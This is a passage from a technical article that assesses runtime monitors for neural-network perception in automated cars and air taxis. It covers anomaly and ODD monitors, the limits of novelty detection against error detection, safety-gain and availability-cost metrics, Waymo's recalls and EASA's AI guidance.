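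The second run was an easy test because the training data now included the scene from the first. A convincing test would use different people, clothes, positions and roads. The paper reports that the monitor did not trigger an emergency stop in the second run, but not whether the car's ordinary planning software stopped for the person, even though the person's safety depends on this once the monitor no longer intervenes.

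The abstract refers to "extensive vehicle testing", but the evaluation describes only these two qualitative trials and gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or computing times. A single success is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5%. A monitor that flagged every image would also have passed the first trial, though not the second.

### How retraining can make the car less safe

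Retraining on flagged scenes widens the nominal envelope, so the anomaly monitor accepts scenes it used to flag. This is an improvement only if the object detector now handles those scenes correctly. An invented example shows what can happen if it does so only sometimes.

| Response to people lying in the road | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Object detector recognises the person | 20% | 80% |
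| Anomaly monitor flags the scene | 95% | 5% |
| Neither happens | 4% | 19% |

Although the object detector has improved greatly, the car is almost five times as likely to have no warning of the person. The last row assumes that the detector and the monitor respond independently. That likelihood would be lower if the monitor still flagged mainly the scenes that the detector got wrong, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a monitor trained to accept people lying down.

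Engineers can avoid this problem by retraining the two networks at different times. They first retrain the object detector and test it on new scenes of the same kind, while the anomaly monitor keeps flagging such scenes. They add these scenes to the monitor's normal data only after the detector passes. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of people lying in the road, it would have to recognise every such person in about 300 independent scenes.

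The recordings are also a biased sample. If both networks make the same mistake and the image looks familiar, the system does not flag or record the scene. Recording some unflagged scenes at random would help find such errors. Recording everything is impractical because the project's sensors produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre, or 6.7 terabytes over a 200-kilometre day. A ten-second recording at 50 km/h takes up 4.6 gigabytes.

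### The planned switch to rule-based detection

After an anomaly flag, the complete system is supposed to stop using the neural networks and detect objects with fixed rules. A program groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and compares each cluster with simple shapes and size limits. A rectangle of suitable size counts as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. Because these rules need no training data, an object's absence from a training set does not make it harder to detect.

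Aslam and colleagues did not validate this switch, and it needs its own tests. For example, the person lying in the road does not resemble an upright cylinder, so a program that discards clusters of unexpected shape could miss the object that caused the switch. Treating every solid cluster in the car's path as an obstacle, whatever its class, would be safer, but it would also make the car brake for harmless objects.

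Lidar resolution also limits the driving speed at which the fallback can work. If neighbouring beams are 0.4° apart, they are 13 centimetres apart at a distance of 19 metres, so two or three of them would hit a person lying on the ground with a height of 30 centimetres. At 62 metres the gap is 43 centimetres, so all the beams might miss. The fallback also uses the same lidar as one of the neural networks, so a dirty or broken lidar would disable both.

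The car can also request help from a remote control centre, which receives its lidar and camera data. An operator there can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer the car remotely or send someone to it. The car's own system takes over again only after the operator confirms that the problem is solved. The car still has to make the first response itself, because at 50 km/h it travels 139 metres in ten seconds, and an operator who needed that long to understand the scene would be too late to help the person in the road.

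An earlier version of the cage had no anomaly monitor but could respond in more ways. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) describes a control component that selects one of five driving modes, including limited autonomous driving and an emergency stop. The team plans to return to this component so that the car can continue safely with reduced functions.

### What a flag should trigger at different speeds

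An emergency stop is a reasonable response in an empty car park. The table shows how stopping distance grows with speed if braking begins after half a second, either hard (8 m/s²) or gently (2 m/s²).

| Speed | Hard braking | Gentle braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2 m | 3 m |
| 30 km/h | 9 m | 22 m |
| 50 km/h | 19 m | 55 m |
| 100 km/h | 62 m | 207 m |
| 130 km/h | 100 m | 344 m |

At 10 km/h, the car can stop for every flagged object with little risk, but at 50 km/h, gentle braking is a better first response if the object is still far away.

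On a motorway at 100 km/h, a driver one second behind another car has a gap of 28 metres. If the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes just as hard, the driver needs a gap of 42 metres to avoid a collision. If the car ahead brakes gently, the gap shrinks by only about 2 metres before the driver behind reacts.

Even a car that stops gently is still in danger, and may endanger others, if it stops in a motorway lane, in a tunnel or on a level crossing. A minimal-risk manoeuvre therefore aims for a state in which the remaining risk is acceptable, which may mean continuing to an exit or the hard shoulder. If that is 500 metres away and the car averages 60 km/h, its perception has to work for another 30 seconds. The model-car study by Aslam and colleagues gives high speed on a highway as an example of when no safe state may be immediately available.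 A system that can keep operating after a failure is called fail-operational.

The response should also depend on which monitor raised the flag. If the two networks disagree about an object 20 metres ahead, the car has a definite place to avoid. The milder response suggested for window alarms is more suitable when an image is unfamiliar but no object has been located, because the car has less information to act on.

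### Recalls of Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has reported several failures in recall filings to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. These failures show that detecting a danger and responding to it correctly are separate problems.

| Events in 2026 | What happened | Cause according to Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19, Phoenix | Cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in six events | The cars did not recognise the signs |
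| April 20, flooded road | A car slowed down for the water but did not stop | The response was too weak |
| May 18, San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes | Wrong priorities, failure to recognise the construction zone, or both |
| October 1 to November 9, freeways | Eleven incidents involving closed lanes | "Unusual circumstances" |

In the flood case, the car had no passengers and the road had a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed, so another detector would not have solved the problem. As an interim remedy, Waymo in effect narrowed the ODD, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with an elevated risk of flooding.

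NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the software update that was the remedy for the April and May construction-zone events. The update improves the recognition of construction zones and gives them higher priority than other freeway hazards. It also makes the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in one. Waymo expanded remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone and began to resume freeway trips on June 25.

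Cars then entered closed lanes again. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three drove into an active closure on US Route 101 on November 5, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California restricted Waymo's permit on November 11, and the company later suspended freeway trips nationwide. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane events and that it was still working on a remedy (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026).

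"Unusual circumstances" is too vague to establish whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or recognised them and responded wrongly, so it is unclear whether an anomaly detector would have helped. The two filings on the spring events do not mention such a detector or any flags from one. This is no evidence that Waymo's cars lack one, because a recall filing describes a defect and its remedy, not the whole design of the car.

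Like the ID.3's second run, a software update does not prove that a problem is solved. NHTSA is investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop the cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations occurred after Waymo announced that the fix was in place. California's regulator wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. Replaying the eleven known incidents would not provide that proof, because the next closure may look different.

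## Unusual inputs and wrong outputs in camera-guided aircraft

A landing aircraft's camera usually views a simpler scene than a car's camera in traffic, and the aircraft's instruments already measure many of the conditions that affect the image. A monitor can therefore check those conditions without analysing the image. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach at the German Aerospace Center for a future air taxi. The air taxi uses a camera to detect people on the landing pad and must not land if anyone is there.

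The flight tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. The object detector was a small version of YOLO trained on aerial photographs and images from earlier flights.

### Limits on height, speed and tilt

The drone was allowed to fly up to 100 metres high and at up to 15 metres a second. The object detector had a narrower ODD, and a set of sub-monitors checked it.

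| Sub-monitor | What it accepts | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 20 to 50 m | Simple limit |
| Speed | 0 to 10 m/s | Simple limit |
| Camera tilt | −10° to +10° | Simple limit |
| Position | Inside four overlapping areas of the airfield | Boundary on a map |
| Image properties | Values common in the training images | Fixed limits and a statistical detector |

Altitude is limited because a person covers only a quarter as many pixels from 80 metres as from 40. Speed is limited because fast flight blurs the image, and camera tilt is limited because a tilted camera views people from the side instead of from above. The map boundary keeps the drone over the airfield, where the background is uniform, with no trees, houses or parked cars.

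The last sub-monitor reduces each image to four numbers between 0 and 1. Brightness is the average grey value, and saturation is the average strength of the colours. The edge value is the share of pixels that still exceed a fixed limit after a filter has picked out sharp changes. Entropy measures how evenly the image uses the 256 grey levels:

H = −[p₀ log₂ p₀ + … + p₂₅₅ log₂ p₂₅₅] / 8,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with grey level i. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, an image that is half black and half white has 0.125, and one that uses all levels equally has 1. Low entropy can indicate poor contrast. The monitor can compare each number with its distribution in the training images, or combine all four in a Mahalanobis distance.

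### What the flights showed

The team made twelve flights and recorded 6,993 images. On each of six flights, it deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°. The team then labelled 587 randomly chosen images, which contained 684 objects.

| | All flights | Only images inside the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were correct (precision) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
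| Share of objects found (recall) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Three simple limits therefore removed most of the poor results, but the size of the improvement depends on the choice of flights. If the drone had left its ODD only occasionally, the figures for all flights would have been close to those in the right-hand column. The results combine all the limits, so they do not show which ones mattered. Torens and colleagues chose the limits from the available training data and their own judgement, whereas the motor-control team measured its network's tolerance first.

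On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at a height of 40 metres and a speed of 5 metres a second with the camera pointing straight down, so it passed every limit check. Brightness, saturation and entropy also stayed near their usual values. But the highest edge value in the taped images was 0.01, while the lowest in the other images was 0.1, so any threshold between those values would have separated every taped image from the others. The flight tested only one strong fault over one airfield, and a lightly smeared lens would be harder to detect.

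Inside its operational design domain (ODD), the object detector still missed 13% of the objects. It can process up to 15 images a second, so it gets many chances to find a person while the aircraft hovers, though it may repeat the same mistake. The ODD's lower limit is 20 metres above the ground, so at a descent rate of 2 metres a second, the pilot would have to watch the pad without the detector's help for the last ten seconds.

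The monitors were not connected to the autopilot. After a flag, the pilot sees a warning light and the number of images rejected in the last 30 seconds, and can abort the landing. An automatic system would also need a rule for when to trust the detector again. Trusting it after a single good image might make the system switch back and forth, while never trusting it again would let one bad image end the automatic landing. False detections of people are also a problem, because an aircraft that rejects every landing site eventually has nowhere to land.

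### Is novelty the wrong target?

The air-taxi monitor checks whether the aircraft has left its ODD and whether the image is unfamiliar, but not whether the object detector is wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor should be judged on how well it detects errors, and that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute.

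A network's scope can be defined as the set of all inputs for which its output is correct. An ideal error monitor accepts exactly those inputs, while an ideal novelty detector accepts exactly the inputs that come from the training distribution. The two disagree when the network is wrong on an input from the training distribution or right on an input from outside it.

| Input | Network is right | Network is wrong |
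|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Both accept | Only the error monitor flags |
| Unfamiliar | Only the novelty detector flags | Both flag |

Guérin and colleagues also object that there is no exact boundary between familiar and OOD inputs. When they brightened a set of photographs, the network's accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points, but it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. Whether to call these photographs OOD is a matter of choice, but anyone can check the network's classification of a labeled photograph against its label.

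To test how much the difference matters, they ran two networks on three sets of small images, pairing each set with nine kinds of unfamiliar data, for 54 scenarios in total. The unfamiliar data were images of unknown classes, altered images (brighter, blurred or coarser) and deliberate attacks. They knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector. With unknown classes, this detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

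Even the 93% is inflated, because the tests contained so many unfamiliar images. Suppose a network is wrong on 5% of familiar images and on every image of an unknown class. A perfect novelty detector would catch 95% of the errors if half of all images showed unknown classes, but only 17% if 1% did.

The choice of target also changed which of the six monitors looked best across the 54 scenarios. *Outside the Box*, which draws boxes around normal activations, was clearly the most cautious when the team counted errors caught, but not when they counted unfamiliar images caught.

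### Leaving out the network's own mistakes

The same argument suggests a simple improvement, which is to fit the monitor only to training images that the network classifies correctly. Engineers usually fit it to all of them. One of the networks in the experiments misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but even so few can greatly widen a monitor's nominal envelope.

Suppose a neuron's activation lies between 1 and 3 for every correctly classified training image of a cat, but one misclassified cat image produces an activation of 9. A box built from all the images runs from 1 to 9 and accepts a new activation of 7, which a box built from only the correctly classified images would flag.

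Guérin and colleagues tried this with a version of *Outside the Box* that uses one box per class. Removing the misclassified images from the monitor's examples of normal data raised the average share of errors caught from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68 after rounding. The gain is small but consistent across the scenarios, and the change takes almost no extra effort because the network stays the same. The team did not test monitors that need a threshold.

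### The case for novelty detectors

One argument for novelty detection is that errors are hard to label in advance. Knowing a network's full scope would require the correct answer for every possible input, so Dario and colleagues call the concept purely theoretical. Engineers can count errors only on images that someone has collected and labelled. A novelty detector needs no examples of failure. The edge check on the drone, for example, worked without any taped images in its training data.

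This reply only partly succeeds. All six monitors that Guérin and colleagues tested also learned from ordinary training data, without a set of failure examples. Their proposal changes how engineers test a monitor, and testing needs labels either way.

A better reply is that a monitor inside the network shares the network's blind spots, unlike a check on the image itself. Dario and colleagues, including three of the four people who wrote the 2022 critique, tested both kinds on the same images and kept all three targets.

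### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

To compare monitors with different targets, Dario and colleagues use three measures from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. In their simplest form, they are shares of all test images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor flags the image.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
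- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right and the monitor flags the image.

Suppose a network is wrong on 200 of 1,000 images, and a monitor flags 90 of those and 60 of the 800 it got right. As fractions of all images, the monitor's safety gain is 0.09 (errors flagged), its residual hazard is 0.11 (errors missed) and its availability cost is 0.06 (correct outputs flagged). Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate without a monitor, here 0.20.

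Flagging 150 images at random would catch about 30 errors and reject 120 correct results, for a safety gain of 0.03 and an availability cost of 0.12. This comparison matters because any monitor can increase its safety gain by flagging more images.

In the general form, engineers score each situation for safety and for mission progress. Safety gain is the average improvement in safety from adding the monitor, and availability cost is the average loss of progress. Residual hazard is the remaining safety gap between the monitored system and one with perfect perception.

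The choice of scores can completely change the conclusion. In one example, a simulated car had to stop for a pedestrian who stepped out from between parked cars. Researchers ran the scene 53 times with different image faults. Their monitor stopped the car if the contrast was too low or an object appeared too suddenly.

| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
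| Detection errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors on individual images, with few false alarms. It prevented half of the accidents, apparently four of eight. Because a single false alarm ended the whole run, a few were enough to take away 80% of the car's driving time.

A second example involved a drone that had to make an emergency landing. A network proposed landing areas, and a monitor rejected those that seemed to contain roads or buildings. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when the team scored each proposed area separately, but only 34% when it scored the place where the drone came down. If the monitor rejects every area, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, so rejecting a good area can make the landing more dangerous.

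### Three monitors for one runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied the simple form of the measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The ODD requires clear daylight and an aircraft position inside a cone in front of the runway, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and within a few degrees of the ideal path. Of the 12,212 synthetic training images, 64% met the position requirements, and the team discarded the rest.

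The three monitors work in sequence:

1. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the cone.
2. The OOD monitor computes brightness, saturation, entropy and edges, as on the air-taxi drone, and flags an image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
3. After the network has run, the error monitor checks whether the values in its last layer before the output fall inside boxes. The team drew these boxes only around correct detections, following the advice from 2022.

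The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed it badly or reported one that was not there. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
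| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

The figure of 0.202 is slightly too low. Every image contains one runway and the network found only 78.1% of the runways, so at least 21.9% of the images must contain an error.

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Flagging 41% of the images at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082 and an availability cost of 0.326, not much worse than the monitors' results. Only the error monitor was clearly better than chance. Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weak evidence, because three random monitors would show the same pattern.

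The ODD monitor is correct to reject images taken from outside the cone, even when the network finds the runway, because an aircraft there should not use the function at all. But the results suggest that this cone is a poor guide to the network's errors, since the network was wrong on about 22% of the images outside it and about 20% of those inside. The limits on the air-taxi drone made a much larger difference, perhaps because its test flights went far beyond them.

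### Fog, blur and noise

In a second experiment, the team altered the test images in five ways and at three strengths. The aircraft's position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes. The table shows some of the results as shares of all images.

| Alteration | Images with an error | Errors caught by the OOD monitor | Errors caught by the error monitor | Correct results rejected by the OOD monitor |
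|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.039 | 0.679 |
| Strong noise | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.047 | 0.184 |
| Medium defocus | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.094 | 0.579 |
| Strong fog | 0.293 | 0.281 | 0.080 | 0.666 |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.134 |

These results give some support to both sides of the dispute. Under strong noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The error monitor flagged 13% of the images, and the network was wrong on just over a third of those, so the monitor caught only 6% of the errors. Flagging the same number of images at random would have caught more. The four image statistics, which don't depend on the network, caught every error.

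However, the OOD monitor achieved this by rejecting practically every noisy image, although the network was still right on 68% of those with weak noise. In strong fog, it rejected 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71%. Dario and colleagues accept this because such conditions are rare. Their ODD also excludes fog, so foggy images should be rejected. The ODD monitor could not check for fog because the test images came without weather data, so the OOD monitor in effect did this instead.

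The OOD monitor's four simple statistics can detect some faults perfectly but miss others altogether. The monitor flagged 19% of images with medium-strength frosted-glass blur, the same share as for unaltered images. This blur may leave enough edges in the image for all four statistics to look normal.

The team concludes that the monitors still reject too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

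### Predicting the dangerous event

An error in an image does not always cause an accident, so the monitor by Lin and colleagues predicts whether the vehicle will break a safety rule. The monitor's safety margin is adjustable.

Engineers write the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. An example is "for the next two seconds, the distance to every obstacle stays above 0.5 metres". A second model predicts the vehicle's path. If the smallest distance to an obstacle along this path is 0.7 metres, the vehicle has 0.2 metres to spare. The monitor raises an alarm if the current safety margin for prediction errors is larger than that, for example 0.3 metres.

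In unfamiliar conditions, predictions get worse and the margin grows, until almost every situation might seem dangerous. Lin and colleagues keep training the path predictor on new data so that its errors and the margin can shrink again. They tested the method on a small-scale car among fixed obstacles and on a race car among moving ones. They report that it caught a high share of the violations in time and lost less precision than the alternatives, even in out-of-distribution conditions.

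This approach also eases the labelling problem, because the vehicle's actual path soon shows whether the prediction was right. But the monitor needs the positions of obstacles. If an air taxi took people's positions only from its camera network and the network missed someone, the predicted landing would look safe. Direct prediction can therefore replace a novelty detector when an unusual input is harmless, but not when it causes the network to miss an obstacle.

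### Fuzzy rules about when a detector fails

The monitor in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) combines two of the targets. It learns from a network's errors but gives its results as operating conditions that people can read. It uses the weather, road type, time of day and five image properties, such as brightness and contrast, to predict whether a YOLO network will miss an object.

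The monitor sorts the training images into groups with similar conditions. Each group has a typical example, the prototype, and a rule that predicts whether the network is reliable there. The rules are fuzzy, which means that an image can belong to a group to some degree:

membership = 1 / (1 + d²/σ²).

Here d is the distance between the image's conditions and the prototype, and σ describes the spread of the group. An image at the prototype has a membership of 1, one at a distance of σ has 0.5, and one at 3σ has 0.1.

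The monitor formed ten groups from 6,127 images in the BDD100K driving dataset and predicted failures in two. The prototype of one group was a dark city street at night, and the prototype of the other was a city street under an overcast sky. The team excluded both conditions from the operational design domain. Unlike a novelty detector, this monitor can learn only from conditions in which someone has already recorded the network's failures.

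The team then compared it with four other monitors on new images, counting a missed car in the vehicle's path as a hazardous error. SG, RH and AC stand for safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost.

| Monitor | SG, all errors | RH, all errors | AC, all errors | SG, hazardous | RH, hazardous | AC, hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
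| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor has the lowest safety gain in both comparisons, although the abstract says it increased safety more than the others. It caught 4% of all errors and none of the hazardous ones. Its loss of availability is low mainly because it flagged only about 3% of the images. It was right about 55% of the images it flagged, somewhat better than the 41% expected from flagging at random.

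Salvi and colleagues argue that the safety gain was low because the exclusions had already removed the worst conditions, leaving little to improve. That is hard to reconcile with a residual hazard of 0.397, which means the network still missed something in about 40% of the images.

The rows are also not fully comparable. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same error rate for every monitor, but the sums range from 0.40 to 0.47. For every monitor except the random one, the hazardous figures are consistent with 13 errors, divided by 2,626 images in some rows and by about 2,290 in others. Thirteen errors are too few to rank the monitors. The neural network seems to have caught 11 of the 13, but it flagged 77% of the images, and flagging images at random at that rate would catch about 10.

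The readable rules may be more useful during development, when engineers decide what the ODD should exclude, than as a monitor on the road.

### European guidance in 2026

In its second concept paper on AI, from March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for all of the targets. Torens and colleagues quote the relevant objectives, three of which concern what the system must be able to monitor.

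| Objective | What the system monitors | Closest target |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-05 | Whether inputs stay within the specified range and distribution | ODD and unfamiliar data |
| EXP-06 | Whether outputs stay within the performance limits | Errors |
| EXP-07 | Whether the confidence in the outputs is high enough | Errors |

Another objective, DA-02, requires developers to write down requirements for ODD monitoring, performance monitoring, the detection of OOD inputs and the recording of data.

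These objectives are guidance, but EASA is now turning them into rules. On November 10, 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act (summarised in EASA, 2026). The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September 10, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA plans a second proposal to adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

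On June 3, 2026, EASA also published a draft of its third concept paper for a ten-week consultation. The draft adds "Level 3" systems, which may operate with little or no human intervention. The air-taxi detector belongs to Level 1 because it only informs the pilot, who makes the decision. If the same detector aborted landings by itself, it would probably belong to a higher level.

Developers still have to work out much of the detail. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, notes that the ODD is central to EASA's approach but developers get no further guidance on defining one. The monitoring objectives that Torens and colleagues quote do not specify a maximum residual hazard or a maximum loss of availability. ASTM F3269-21, a standard for switching from a complex function to a simpler one, also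 leaves developers to set the switching thresholds.
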